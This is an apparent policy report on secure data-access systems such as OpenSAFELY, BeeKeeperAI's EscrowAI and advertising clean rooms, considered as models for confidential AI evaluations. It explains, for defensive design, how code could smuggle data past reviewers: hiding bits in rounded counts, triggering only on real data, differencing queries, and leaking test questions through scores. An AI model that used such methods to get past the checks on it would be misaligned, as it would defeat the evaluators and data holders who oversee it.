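Nobody has to read the code before it runs. Nab and colleagues encourage peer code review but do not enforce it, and the automatic tests show only that a program finishes without crashing. Approval before a run covers the researcher and the project. The main control on the code is that researchers know other people will be able to read it. OpenSAFELY's jobs site publicly lists every run, with a link to the exact version of the code that ran. Researchers may keep the code private during the analysis, but must publish it when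 they share the results or within 12 months of its first run on real data, whichever comes first.

The volume of requests helps explain why the platform relies on publishing code. OpenSAFELY's *Logs* for June 2026 show request numbers above 26,300. That total probably includes many failed runs and the institute's own tests, but reading the code behind every request would still need a large staff. Nab and colleagues found that all 59 completed papers from the platform indexed by January 2024 had shared their code, compared with under 0.5% in medical research generally. They leave to future research the question of whether this openness has led to more review.

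Researchers also see their results in Airlock before the two checkers do. A dishonest researcher could write a patient's details into a file that looks like a summary table, rename the identifier column, and read the file on screen without ever requesting its release. The automatic controls are meant to catch accidents and would probably miss this. The code would remain as evidence against the researcher, but that would deter an academic more than an employee of a foreign government.

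The promise that nobody sees the records also applies only to researchers. According to *Ursodeoxycholic acid and severe COVID-19 outcomes in a cohort study*, platform developers at the Bennett Institute with NHS England contracts can access the pseudonymised tables to build the tools. The computers are hosted by TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), which already stored the records for GPs, so patients do not have to trust a new host.

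### Speed, scale and the 2026 expansion

The checkers are researchers who use the platform. According to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), they received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022 and answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven. They also logged their working time for 75 requests, of which about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than half an hour. The waiting times run only to the first reply, so a researcher who has to correct a table waits again. Even so, these times compare well with the ten days or more that researchers wait at some of the busier British centres. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* now gives a target of five working days.

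By spring 2026, OpenSAFELY (2026) counted more than 200 projects by analysts at 30 organisations and more than 100 published outputs. Almost all of that work concerned COVID-19, because the government's 2020 directions allowed nothing else. New directions in 2025 allowed a pilot of research on any health topic, and by January 2026 more than 80% of GP practices had agreed to take part. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026), NHS England began accepting applications in February at £25,000 per project and promised decisions by the end of May. The GP advisers were still reviewing applications in August, which suggests the timetable slipped. The pilot ends on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends it.

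Contract problems have interrupted the service more visibly than technical faults have. In July 2024 researchers could run no new analyses on TPP's records until the platform had dealt with a gap in how it honoured patient opt-outs and NHS England had signed a data processing agreement with TPP. The service reopened there in August. Optum's half remained closed into January 2026 while NHS England and Optum agreed on funding. That month OpenSAFELY (2026) recorded that Optum had signed an initial contract. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists a contract with the company at £2.27 million including tax for up to 12 months. A host that must run the code can stop the work by declining to sign a contract, and in a test between states the host's government could do the same.

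The software can also run in other countries. The oversight group's January minutes describe a pilot in a US data centre with the Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to measure illness and early death. Each country could keep its records within its borders and run the same published program.

### Free code, a restricted language or a fixed menu

OpenSAFELY combines two ways of controlling what a program may do. The analysis stage lets researchers write freely in ordinary programming languages, and relies on publication and output checking to expose abuse. The extraction stage requires ehrQL, a restricted language that is easier for other people to read and can have protections such as rounding built in. A restricted language limits the form of a researcher's questions more than their content. For example, a valid query for everyone of a certain age with two particular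 rare diseases may match only one person.

DataSHIELD, an open-source system for health studies whose data sit in several institutions, uses a fixed menu. The analyst works from her own computer in R, but the server at each institution accepts only functions that the data holder has installed. Some functions create a new variable on the server and return nothing. Others return a summary, and refuse if it would rest on too few people. To fit a regression model across three hospitals, the analyst's computer sends each of them the current estimate of the coefficients, β. Hospital k replies with a vector s<sub>k</sub>, which indicates the direction in which its patients' data would move the estimate, and a matrix I<sub>k</sub>, which indicates how much information those data carry. The computer then calculates

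β<sub>new</sub> = β + (I<sub>1</sub> + I<sub>2</sub> + I<sub>3</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>3</sub>)

and repeats the exchange until β stops changing. The answer is the same as if the hospitals had pooled their records. OpenSAFELY handles separate databases more simply. For *Eleven key measures for monitoring general practice clinical activity during COVID-19*, the researchers ran the same code at both record suppliers, covering 48 million adults, and combined the summary results after checkers had released them.

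With a fixed menu, the data holder reviews each function once and analysts get answers without waiting for a checker. The price is that nobody can use a method until someone has packaged it and every institution has installed it. The menu also needs review as a whole, because harmless functions can be dangerous together. Suppose a menu offers averages and covariances, and lets the analyst supply a column of her own numbers. If she supplies a column e that has a 1 for patient i and 0 for the other n − 1 patients, then for any confidential variable x

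cov(x, e) = (x<sub>i</sub> − x̄) / (n − 1)

where x̄ is the average. She knows n and can ask for x̄, so she can work out x<sub>i</sub>, the patient's exact value. Banning columns with a single 1 would not be enough, because about n columns of random numbers provide enough equations to solve for every patient.

Most research data centres restrict the code much less. They let researchers explore the real records interactively, then hold any files they want to take out in an "airlock" until someone has checked them. At ICODA (2021), an international alliance for COVID-19 data, the project's lead or the workspace administrator checked each export, and an outsider checked it again if required. This suits exploratory research, since people find problems in data by looking at it, but it cannot keep a test secret, because a developer's engineer who has seen the questions can remember them.

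For AI evaluation, the choice between a fixed menu of programs and custom code could differ by component. A grader that compares multiple-choice answers with a key and returns the share correct could come from a short menu that both sides have read. The developer's code for running its model is too elaborate for a menu, so it would have to be custom code that goes through some form of review.

### What a reader of code can miss

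Code review is best at catching honest mistakes. Automatic tests catch the simplest ones, which are common. Nab and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of R research files failed when someone reran them. A human reader can also notice that a program excludes the wrong patients or uses an incomplete list of diagnosis codes. In one effort to repeat published studies, an unspecified list of codes for a lung disease contributed to a 26% difference in the number of patients.

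Over-detailed results are harder to catch from the code alone. A reviewer can see that a program breaks its counts down by age, region and diagnosis, but whether any group contains only two people depends on the records, so OpenSAFELY needs people to check outputs even after a careful review of the code.

A deliberate attempt to smuggle data out may defeat both kinds of check. If every count in a table is rounded to a multiple of five, each ends in 0 or 5. A malicious program could choose that digit to encode one bit of a hidden message, changing no count by more than five. A table of 200 counts would carry 200 bits, enough for a dozen dates of birth from the last century at 16 bits each. The checkers would see an ordinary table with no small numbers. Someone reading the code might notice the odd rounding step, but a skilled programmer could make it look like a clumsy attempt at disclosure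 control.

A program could also act normally until it meets a value that occurs only in the real data, so a reviewer using mock data would never see it behave differently. A machine-learning model is the extreme case, because the code that loads it may be a few readable lines while its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading. In 2024 OpenSAFELY limited the analytical methods its users may apply, partly because it could not pay for the computing and partly because nobody had worked out how to check some machine-learning outputs safely. NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026) minutes for June record a query from the GP advisers about machine learning in one application from the University of Bristol.

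A reviewer of a 200-line analysis does not read the hundreds of thousands of lines in the libraries of ready-made code that it imports. OpenSAFELY supplies these libraries itself in fixed, public versions, so a researcher cannot bring in a doctored one. Everyone still has to trust the team that assembles the packages.

Better tools would help reviewers, but computer scientists have proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a given thing, such as write out a patient's record. A reviewer can still reject any program she cannot follow, and restricted languages and fixed menus make such programs rarer.

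### When the code is secret

OpenSAFELY's strongest safeguard is the publication of code, because anyone can look for problems in it at any time. Publication also makes it easy to run the code at the data holder's site, since there are no secrets in it to protect. Neither advantage extends to commercial algorithms whose code must stay secret. In June the GP advisers supported a study of shingles vaccination and dementia co-sponsored by GSK, the vaccine's manufacturer, while they were still discussing rules for commercial applicants. GSK can accept publication because it wants an answer about its vaccine and the analysis code contains no secrets. Aidoc could not accept it for its scan-reading software, and neither could an AI developer whose code reveals how its model works.

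One substitute is an independent reviewer who reads the code under a confidentiality agreement and tells the data holder whether it is acceptable. This keeps human judgement but replaces many potential readers with one or two, and nobody else can catch any mistakes they make. Rival governments would also struggle to agree on a reviewer.

Another substitute is automated review of hidden source code inside an enclave, so that no human reviewer can leak the code. But both sides need to know what the reviewing software checks for before they can rely on it. A dishonest programmer with a copy of that software could then privately test versions of the code until one passed.

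The third option does not require anyone to understand the code. The parties agree on a version, record its hash, let the enclave run only that version, and tightly limit its output. If a run can return only M different results, then k runs can reveal at most k × log<sub>2</sub>M bits, whatever the code does in secret. A score in whole points from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, or just under 7 bits, so a malicious program would need about 150,000 runs to leak a million bits of test questions through the score. A few bits could still reveal something valuable, such as whether the test covers a particular weapon. The limit also holds only if information can leave solely through the score, so running times and error messages would need limits too.

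Which side's code needs restricting also depends on who receives the score. If only the evaluator receives it, the developer's code cannot use it to steal the questions, but the evaluator's code could use it to leak facts about the model. If both sides receive it, either side's code could use it to leak the other's secrets.

AI tests could still have a public log in a reduced form. OpenSAFELY's log already identifies the exact version of the code for each run, and its 12-month rule allows a delay between running code and publishing it. An AI test could publish the hash of the grading code on the day of the run, and the code itself once the evaluator had retired the questions. Anyone could then confirm that the published code was the code that ran. An evaluator who had hidden something in the code could be exposed later, but any information it had extracted would already have left.

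## BeeKeeperAI: validating clinical algorithms inside enclaves

BeeKeeperAI is an American company whose platform, EscrowAI, runs a developer's secret algorithm on a hospital's patient records inside an enclave. Neither the developer nor the hospital can see what the other has supplied, so the developer, unlike OpenSAFELY's users, does not have to publish its code. EscrowAI is the closest commercial match to an AI evaluation in which both the model and the test questions are secret, but almost all public information about it comes from the company, its suppliers or its investors.

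### The first trial and what followed

The platform began at the Center for Digital Health Innovation at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In 2020 UCSF announced a collaboration with Intel, whose chips provided the enclaves; Microsoft, whose Azure cloud hosted them; and Fortanix, a security company whose software managed the encryption. Michael Blum, the doctor who directed the centre, said much of the cost of its earlier algorithms came from acquiring, preparing and annotating data.

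The first trial was to use an algorithm that identifies injured emergency patients who need a blood transfusion. The partners planned to run it on simulated patients. Clinicians already knew the algorithm worked, so it could serve as a reference standard, and the trial would mainly test the platform. The data would sit in one enclave and the algorithm in another, with a secure connection between them. The partners also planned to check whether an intruder could reach either at any point.

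In April 2021 Fortanix (2021) quoted Blum as saying that BeeKeeperAI had "successfully validated" the transfusion algorithm. The partners do not appear to have published anything more on the algorithm's accuracy or on the intrusion test. For use between states, the lack of detail on the intrusion test is the more serious gap. The index of press releases and blog posts on the company's website, credited to Blum, lists no research paper. VentureBeat described the proof of concept in an article sponsored by Intel, which had also funded the work with a grant.

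There is also little record of work on real patient data. According to Microsoft, in June 2021 the platform sent algorithms to two data holders' cloud environments and ran them on protected patient data. But when BeeKeeperAI announced a project with the drug company Novartis in October 2022, it called the project the first use of enclaves to run an algorithm on protected health data without anyone seeing it. The two claims conflict unless BeeKeeperAI was using a narrower definition that it did not explain.

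In the best-documented project, Novartis tested an algorithm meant to detect a rare childhood disease. UCSF supplied the records of 28 children with the disease and 2,000 matched children without it. BeeKeeperAI's staff helped UCSF's experts select and standardise the data before encryption, but the company did not say whether its staff saw the records. Novartis's scientists received a performance report, adjusted the algorithm and ran it again on the same data. BeeKeeperAI reported a significant improvement but gave no figures.

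Intel's *Privacy Preserving Data Collaboration Methods that Accelerate Healthcare Innovation* mentions work on three other clinical models, including one for detecting COVID-19, also without results. BeeKeeperAI became an independent company in April 2022, when it licensed the technology from UCSF and Blum took leave to run the company. Microsoft had expected EscrowAI to go on sale in March 2022, but it was not released commercially until May 2023. SecurityWeek later reported that the company had raised $12.1 million.

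### From data specification to performance report

An EscrowAI project starts with a written statement that the hospital and the developer must both approve. The statement describes the model, the data it needs, the output the developer wants and any conflicts of interest, according to *Assurance Resource Providers*, a list kept by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body that promotes standards for medical AI. A developer with a heart-failure algorithm might ask for the scans, blood tests and diagnoses of every adult admitted in a certain year.

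The hospital then selects matching records, puts them into the required format and labels them with the correct answers, which the enclave will use to score the algorithm. The hospital itself attests that the data meet the specification. It encrypts them on its own computers and uploads them to its own Azure account. According to Microsoft's *BeeKeeperAI delivers the secure future of AI development with Azure Confidential Ledger* (2023), the hospital then creates a secure link through which only the project's enclave can fetch the data.

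Once the developer has the hospital's attestation, it encrypts its model and uploads it. EscrowAI wraps the model in a container, a package with everything a program needs to run. According to *Realizing the full potential of healthcare AI*, an undated BeeKeeperAI e-book, the developer next requests a run and the hospital accepts it. EscrowAI then creates an enclave in the hospital's Azure account. The hospital has to prepare that account once, which includes installing the EscrowAI application. BeeKeeperAI estimates that the preparation takes a few hours.

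The enclave must pass attestation before it can decrypt anything. BeeKeeperAI's *EscrowAI v1.5.1 System Capabilities* (2024) lists a key manager run by an unnamed third party. EscrowAI automates the attestation check, and BeeKeeperAI describes no step in which the hospital or the developer compares the enclave's measurement with published code, as Trask and colleagues would have each party do in an AI test. Both customers rely on BeeKeeperAI to have built the surrounding software honestly. This suits a hospital without enclave specialists, but a government would want its own engineers to check the measurement.

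Inside the enclave, EscrowAI decrypts the data and the algorithm, runs the algorithm on the data and writes a report of performance figures and general characteristics of the data. It sends the report to the developer, then destroys the enclave and the copies inside it. BeeKeeperAI's *Rethinking Data Access* (2022) describes the report as approved by the health system, though it is unclear whether the hospital reads each finished report or agrees only to its format. A ledger that nobody can alter afterwards records which version of the algorithm ran on which version of the data.

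| Step | Hospital | Algorithm owner |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the project | Reads the overview of the model and the data requirements | Reads the hospital's disclosures |
| Preparing the data | Sees every record and label | Sees only the hospital's attestation |
| Loading the algorithm | Sees an encrypted package | Sees its own model |
| Running | Can refuse the run, but cannot look inside the enclave | Cannot see the records |
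| Reporting | Approves the report or its format | Sees performance figures and a summary of the data |

BeeKeeperAI says it sees neither the data nor the model at any of these steps. The Novartis project suggests that this claim may not cover help with preparing the data. The claim also describes how the software is designed to work, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of it.

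### Does anyone inspect the algorithm?

Nobody appears to inspect the algorithm for hidden behaviour. EscrowAI's listed capabilities include packaging the algorithm, checking the content of reports and logging runs, but not reviewing the algorithm's code. The hospital reads an overview that the developer wrote. On its current website, BeeKeeperAI adds in *Scale Agentic AI Without the Risk or the Runaway Cost* that people attest that the proper data and models have entered the enclave. This could catch a wrong file, but not harmful content in the correct one.

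The company's e-book criticises ordinary federated learning, in which a model trains at several hospitals, because a hospital has no way to make sure that the algorithm is not "a nefarious model". EscrowAI cannot make sure of this either, but it confines the algorithm to an enclave. A hostile algorithm could still read the records, but only the report is supposed to leave the enclave.

Confinement works well against bulk theft but less well against a developer who wants a single fact. Suppose a dishonest developer wants to know whether a certain politician is a patient at the hospital. If the data specification includes dates of birth and postcodes, the algorithm can look for hers and, if it finds them, give wrong answers for every patient. The report would show poor accuracy, which is an ordinary result, so no content check would block it. The developer would learn that she is a patient,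 which could be valuable information. EscrowAI makes this easier than older methods because it runs on identifiable records, which the company presents as an advantage over removing personal details. The hospital's best defences are to refuse fields that the algorithm doesn't need and to limit the number of runs.

A program can also leak information through its behaviour. *Genie* (2018), a design for a platform to analyse genetic and health data, confines a closed-source model to a container within the enclave and tightly controls what comes out. Its software also adds dummy operations and reorders real ones, so that the model cannot signal to someone watching its memory or disk use. In EscrowAI, leaks about patients matter less, because the hospital controls the account and already holds their records. Leaks about the model would matter more, because the developer wants to hide it from the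 hospital. BeeKeeperAI does not list a defence of this kind. However, the patent database Trea includes an application on measuring "data exfiltration vulnerability" among Blum's filings, so the company has at least thought about leaks.

The developer's risk also depends on who hosts the enclave. When it runs in the hospital's Azure account, Microsoft has the physical machine, so hospital staff cannot tamper with the chip. But CHAI also lists an on-premise version of EscrowAI, and a hospital that owned the machine could attempt physical attacks that chip makers' guarantees don't cover. Few hospitals would try, but an AI developer could not assume the same of a rival government. CHAI's listing also covers only small and medium-sized language models, so it would exclude a leading developer's largest model.

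### How much time does it save?

The company's estimates of the time saved have varied considerably. In Intel's white paper, BeeKeeperAI's co-founder Mary Beth Chalk said that conventional validation of one model took three to five years and cost $3 million to $5 million, and claimed that enclaves halved the time and almost halved the cost. The company's 2022 data sheet covered only contracts and internal approvals, which it said took 9 to 18 months. It promised to cut this by 50–60%, leaving roughly four to nine months. The e-book starts from 12 to 18 months and claims a cut of up to 90%, leaving as little as five to eight weeks. In 2025 Blum spoke of testing models "in days—not months", though he may not have been counting the time spent on contracts.

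BeeKeeperAI has not supported any of these figures by comparing the time a named project took with that of a comparable one, and no hospital appears to have published such a comparison. The e-book cites the company's own website for the cost of conventional development. The savings Microsoft reports, up to 12 months and $1 million to $3 million, are also estimates by BeeKeeperAI's team.

Some saving is plausible. A hospital that keeps its records in its own account can skip removing personal details, and signing an agreement carries less legal risk. However, it still has to find the right patients, standardise their records and label them, work that Blum named in 2020 as a major cost. The parties also still need contracts that satisfy health-privacy law. EscrowAI appears to avoid the delay of code review, a main bottleneck in secure AI tests, by omitting the review.

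### Mount Sinai and the Coalition for Health AI

CHAI certifies organisations that help to test medical AI, which it calls assurance resource providers. In 2025 BeeKeeperAI announced that the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, and Morehouse School of Medicine, in Atlanta, would use EscrowAI to let developers test models on the schools' data about chronic heart failure. BeeKeeperAI described this as the first working arrangement under CHAI's certification. The two schools agreed on shared data specifications and planned to publish catalogues of their data. One reason for the project is that many algorithms have had little testing on people with few resources, a group Morehouse serves. Neither school appears to have published test results yet.

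Mount Sinai is the data holder and host, and it has also invested in BeeKeeperAI, whose software issues the report. Both the company and CHAI disclose the investment, but not the size of the stake. The stake gives Mount Sinai a reason to want EscrowAI to attract customers, though no obvious reason to favour one algorithm over another. Developers will probably prefer a platform on which their algorithms score well.

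CHAI's rules address part of this problem. Hospitals must disclose financial interests that could affect the quality of their data, and developers must disclose their ties to hospitals. CHAI forbids both groups from withholding unfavourable data or linking payment to a good result. BeeKeeperAI charges by the number of computing locations and the length of the project, so its fee does not depend on the score either.

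BeeKeeperAI has to enforce the conflict-of-interest rules on its own customers, and it is penalized if it fails to. CHAI can issue a written warning, then suspend BeeKeeperAI's certification for three months, then remove the certification for at least a year. These penalties could work in an industry where hospitals care about the certificate, but they would do little to restrain a government, which could do without one. CHAI's scheme also depends on honest disclosure, because it describes no inspection of the records.

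### Sending the model to the hospital instead

MedPerf, which sends trained models to hospitals, protects patients' records as well as EscrowAI does but leaves the developer's model open to copying. In return, the hospital can watch what the program does, cut its network connection and compare individual predictions with patients' files. A developer gains little from an enclave if the model is already public or if the developer trusts the hospital's contract.

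Another option is a validation service, in which a hospital or a company with access to hospital records runs the developer's model and returns a score. Because the service's staff can see both the model and the data, they can examine the model for strange behaviour and investigate its mistakes, but both sides must trust them. Rival states can't easily find someone they both trust, which makes EscrowAI's design more attractive to them despite its weaker checks.

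The difference is greatest when the algorithm and the label disagree. In the London trial of Aidoc's software, 81 of the 93 alarms were correct, but the original reports had missed 11 of those 81. If an enclave had scored the algorithm against the original reports, it would have counted those 11 correct findings as false alarms, and the measured share of correct alarms would have fallen from 87% to 75%. Nobody reading the performance report could have told that the doctors were wrong. An enclave could send the list of disagreements to the hospital alone, which would reveal nothing new about the patients. But each prediction on the list would reveal a little about the model, so the developer might want to limit its length.

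### Why an accurate score can still mislead

Whether a score means anything depends on the file of records behind it, and in EscrowAI the developer cannot look at that file.

The wrong mix of patients is a common problem. Suppose an algorithm detects 90% of the children with a rare disease and correctly clears 95% of the others. The share of its alarms that are correct also depends on π, the proportion of children who have the disease:

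share of correct alarms = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

In a sample like Novartis's, with 28 sick children among 2,028, the prevalence π is about 1.4% and one alarm in five is correct. If the disease affected one child in 10,000 in the general population, fewer than two alarms in a thousand would be correct. Both figures would be accurate for the same algorithm, but a hospital that saw only the first might buy a system that overwhelms its doctors with false alarms.

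The population can differ in ways that no formula corrects. A model trained on one maker's scanner may fail on another's, and the brain-tumour model's accuracy on MedPerf varied widely between institutions. EscrowAI's report includes a summary of the data, which would show if the patients were mostly elderly or mostly men, but the summary only helps with characteristics that somebody thought to include.

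Poor labels can push a score in either direction. An algorithm that is better than the doctors who wrote the labels scores too low, as in the Aidoc example, while one that learned from similar labels and makes the same mistakes scores too high. A developer who never sees the records can't tell whether a poor score is due to the algorithm or the labels.

Testing repeatedly on the same patients also raises scores. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an algorithm on 28 sick children, each version has a true detection rate of 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. By luck alone, the best version will typically find 26 of the 28 cases, or 93%. The adjustments Novartis's scientists made could start fitting those particular children even if the scientists never saw a child's record, and BeeKeeperAI described the algorithm as ready for further validation at other hospitals. The ledger lets a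 regulator see how many versions ran on the same data. A BeeKeeperAI vice president claimed in 2023 that the company could prove with "absolute certainty" that a developer had never seen the test data before its final run. That claim goes too far, because the ledger records only what happens in EscrowAI and would not show whether the hospital had given the developer the same records by another route.

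The hardest case is a data holder who chooses the records to get a particular result. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, of which 100 are blurred, and an algorithm reads 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the blurred ones correctly. Its accuracy on all the scans is 91.5%. If the hospital leaves out the blurred scans, perhaps innocently, because they are awkward to label, the report will show 95%. A hospital that wanted a lower price from the vendor could include only the blurred ones. In either case the file would pass attestation, match its fingerprint and probably meet the specification.

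Several measures would make this harder. The specification could require data on every patient admitted between two dates, which would leave the hospital less to choose. The hospital could fix the fingerprint of the data before the algorithm arrives, so that it cannot swap the file after seeing a score. An auditor accepted by both sides could compare a random sample with the original files. The auditor would see patients' records but not the algorithm, so this would require less trust than a full validation service.

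In an AI evaluation, the evaluator writes the questions as well as choosing them. A government could make a rival's model look dangerous by filling a "biological weapons" test with textbook questions that any competent model would answer, or make it look weak by putting wrong answers in the key. There is no equivalent of a hospital register to check such a test against. The evaluator could commit to a fingerprint of each question in advance, and after the run both sides could draw some questions at random for the developer to inspect. The evaluator could not reuse those questions, but the developer would have some evidence about the quality of the rest.

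## Advertising clean rooms: automatic limits on queries and results

BeeKeeperAI's customers agree on one algorithm, one set of records and one report. Advertisers and publishers run many queries about each other's customers, often the same ones every day, and the results are too many for people to check. So they use data clean rooms, where software decides which queries may run and which results may leave.

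Suppose a retailer pays a newspaper to advertise a coffee machine. The newspaper knows which subscribers saw the advertisement, and the retailer knows who bought the machine. They want to know how many people did both, but neither wants to hand over its customer list, because the list is valuable and privacy law may forbid sharing it.

### Matching two customer lists

The two lists need a common identifier, usually an email address. Both companies hash their addresses with the same function, so the same address always gives the same hash and software can match the lists without handling readable addresses. Snowflake's *Design custom templates* shows such a query, which joins two tables wherever the hashed emails match and counts the matches in each city.

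Hashing alone protects very little. A newspaper that received the retailer's hashed list could hash its own subscribers' addresses and see which of them were on it. The clean room therefore has to withhold the hashed lists from both companies and return only the query result.

Many people give different companies different addresses, so matching on a single identifier misses some customers. *PrivacyGo* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at TikTok, describes the usual solution, known in the industry as waterfall matching. The software matches on the most reliable identifier first, such as email, sets the matched records aside, and then tries the next identifier, such as phone number, on the rest. If the software instead simply matches on each identifier separately, it can reveal that one customer has two accounts.

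The result is usually a table of totals, but AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, also offers a query that returns a row for every person on both lists. Companies use these rows to add details to customer profiles or to choose whom to advertise to. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other firms, uses the term "activation" for exporting results to either participating company's account or to an outside service.

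### The rules in three products

Google Ads Data Hub lets advertisers analyse data about their advertisements on Google's services together with their own customer data. Google is both data holder and host, and it sets the same privacy rules for everyone. In AWS Clean Rooms and Snowflake Data Clean Rooms, two or more companies bring tables, and each sets rules for its own.

| | Google Ads Data Hub | AWS Clean Rooms | Snowflake Data Clean Rooms |
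|---|---|---|---|
| Form of query | The customer's own query, which software scans for banned functions | Totals, lists of matches or custom queries | Templates with blanks for tables and columns |
| Approval of custom queries | Software checks | Every company whose table the query uses must allow the query or its author | Companies share templates with chosen users and should read them first |
| Smallest group in a result | 50 people, or 10 for clicks and purchases | Any minimum from 2 to 100,000, if the data holder sets one | No minimum of its own, but the data holder can add one to its table or the template |
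| Permitted columns | No user identifiers in results | The data holder can limit which columns a query filters on, matches on or shows | The data holder lists columns for matching, showing and exporting |
| Noise | Optional | Optional, but not together with a minimum group size | Optional |
| Who receives results | The customer | Whichever members the companies choose | The user who runs the template, or the account named for an export |

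The minimum group size works like the minimum count in research data centres, except that no person reviews cases near the limit. Google's *Privacy checks* gives the example of a campaign with 48 users, which the software drops from the results because the minimum is 50. Customers can ask for a row that adds up everything the software dropped, so that their totals stay correct. Some data holders set higher minimums. Instacart's *Privacy protection* states that most of the grocery-delivery company's query templates require at least 100 users.

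A minimum group size alone is easy to evade. A query could add up the salaries of 100 people but count everyone outside one postcode as zero, so that if only one of them lives there, the total is that person's salary. This artificially creates the dominance problem that output checkers look for. AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds* explains that AWS Clean Rooms blocks such expressions by default but lets a data holder permit them for a trusted partner. AWS also rejects queries that look for people missing from a partner's protected list, because a minimum group size cannot protect the people on that list when none of them contributes to the answer.

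When two companies set different limits, AWS applies the stricter one. If one requires 100 people per row and the other 150, a query that uses both tables must have at least 150 people per row. The output does not show that the software has removed anything. AWS also lets a data holder decide whether anyone may use query results for machine learning.

Snowflake's rules depend more on the template. A data holder can list the columns that others may see, but the software checks the list only if the template contains an instruction to do so. A template without that instruction still runs, so Snowflake tells customers to examine each template.

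None of the three companies' guides to these controls mentions an enclave. Customers have to rely on the provider to apply the rules and, as in any ordinary cloud service, to keep its own staff out of the data. Enclave-based clean rooms exist as research prototypes. *HasTEE+* (2024) describes one that matches two lists inside an enclave and encrypts the results, so a company that only supplies data cannot read them. As in an AI test, the parties would still need to audit the code and limit the results.

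### Two permitted totals that reveal one customer

Suppose the newspaper brings a list of 1,000 subscribers who saw the coffee-machine advertisement, and the retailer requires every result to cover at least 100 buyers. The newspaper runs a query, deletes a subscriber called Anna from its list, and runs the same query again.

| Newspaper's list | Buyers | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 subscribers | 212 | €9,540 |
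| The same list without Anna | 211 | €9,396 |

Both results meet the minimum group size, but subtracting one from the other shows that Anna is a customer of the retailer and spent €144. If the two rows had been identical, the newspaper would have learned that she bought nothing. Statisticians call this differencing. AWS's *Considerations and limitations* gives a similar example with salaries and warns that a minimum group size does not prevent differencing.

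AWS lets data holders forbid queries that filter on a particular person, and its *Comparison controls* shows how this stops an advertiser from asking about one user ID. But the newspaper can get around this by editing its own list instead of naming Anna in its query.

A newspaper could check every subscriber faster than by removing them one at a time. *AnonPSI* (2024) describes a method that repeatedly splits the list in half. Suppose a query on eight people finds three customers. A query on the first four also finds three, so none of the other four is a customer. A query on the first two finds two, so both are customers and one of the next two must be. A query on the third person finds none, so the fourth is the last customer. The four queries have settled all eight cases. A minimum of 100 would block such small counts, but a newspaper that already knew of 100 customers could add them to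 every list and subtract them from every answer.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks of this type on systems that reveal only the size of the overlap between two lists. In a simulated COVID-19 contact-tracing system, the best attack identified about 26 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs. Du and colleagues ran similar attacks on advertising matches. After 20 runs, the attacks exposed up to about 6% of memberships, and using four identifiers more than doubled their success rate, for example from 2.5% to 6.6%. Those rates are modest, but an attacker targeting one person needs only two runs.

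### Caps and overlap checks

The simplest defence is to cap the number of queries. In October 2025 AWS (2025) introduced budgets that limit how often anyone can query a table or use it to train or run a custom machine-learning model. A budget can cover a day, a week, a month or the whole project. According to AWS's *AccessBudget*, use is unlimited unless the data holder sets a budget, and the data holder can reset a budget at any time.

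A cap on queries doesn't make results less accurate, but the companies get fewer of them. It protects a long list much better than it protects one person such as Anna. Each count from a list of 1,000 subscribers gives at most about 10 bits of information, so if each subscriber has a 50% chance of being a customer, the newspaper needs at least 100 queries to learn which of them are customers. It needs fewer if customers are rare.

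Google's software also compares each new result with the customer's earlier results, user by user, and drops any row that is too similar to an old one. The second query about Anna would fail because its buyers differ from the first set by one person. If the new result as a whole is too similar to an earlier one, the software drops all of it. This can happen even when the two results come from different campaigns, if many of the same people are in both.

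An overlap check leaves the remaining numbers exact, but it removes some rows from honest customers' results. A company that runs the same report every day builds up a history of nearly identical results, and a small change in the data can cause the software to block a report that worked the day before. Google compares results with "your previous results", which suggests that two companies could each run one of two overlapping queries and privately subtract the answers. AWS tells its customers to assume the other parties are working together to extract individual records, which would be the right assumption between states too.

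### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy, which adds random noise to results, still protects people when partners combine their answers afterwards. A program M satisfies the simplest version if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. When ε is small, each result is almost as likely with Anna's records as without them, so the newspaper learns little about her from the result. Suppose the newspaper thinks there is a 1% chance that Anna is a customer. If ε is 1, no result can raise that estimate above about 2.7%. If ε is 5, a result could raise it to about 60%. AWS's *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput* allows values from 1 to 20, and at 20 the formal guarantee provides almost no protection.

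Each query uses up some ε, and the amounts add up, so ten queries at 0.1 each use a total of 1. The data holder therefore sets a maximum total ε, called a privacy budget, and the software refuses further queries once it is used up. Without a budget, the newspaper could repeat one query many times and average the results to reduce the noise. For example, averaging 100 runs would shrink noise of about 30 people either way to about 3.

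A privacy budget can also be too generous to protect the data. AWS's *Differential privacy policy* describes an option to renew the budget every month, and warns that repeated queries on the same rows can then reveal unlimited information over time. The option makes sense for companies that add new data each month, but would be a poor choice for a fixed list.

Noise reduces accuracy much more in small groups than in large ones. AWS's *Configuring differential privacy policy (optional)* explains that a setting of 30 users puts a count of distinct people within about 30 of the true figure with high probability. The newspaper's 212 buyers could be reported as anything from about 182 to 242, an error of up to 14%. Removing Anna changes the true count by one, so the noise hides her well. In a demonstration by AWS, an overlap of 3,227,643 customers became 3,227,604 after the presenter deleted one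 person's records. Nobody could learn anything useful about that person from the drop of 39, and an error of that size hardly matters in a count of 3 million.

Totals of money need much more noise than counts of people, because one person can change a total by more than one. AWS multiplies the noise by the maximum number of purchases it counts per person and by the maximum value of a purchase. If those limits are 3 and €500, the same setting adds noise of up to about €45,000 to a true total of €9,540, which makes the answer useless. With 100,000 buyers spending €45 each, the same noise would be 1% of the total.

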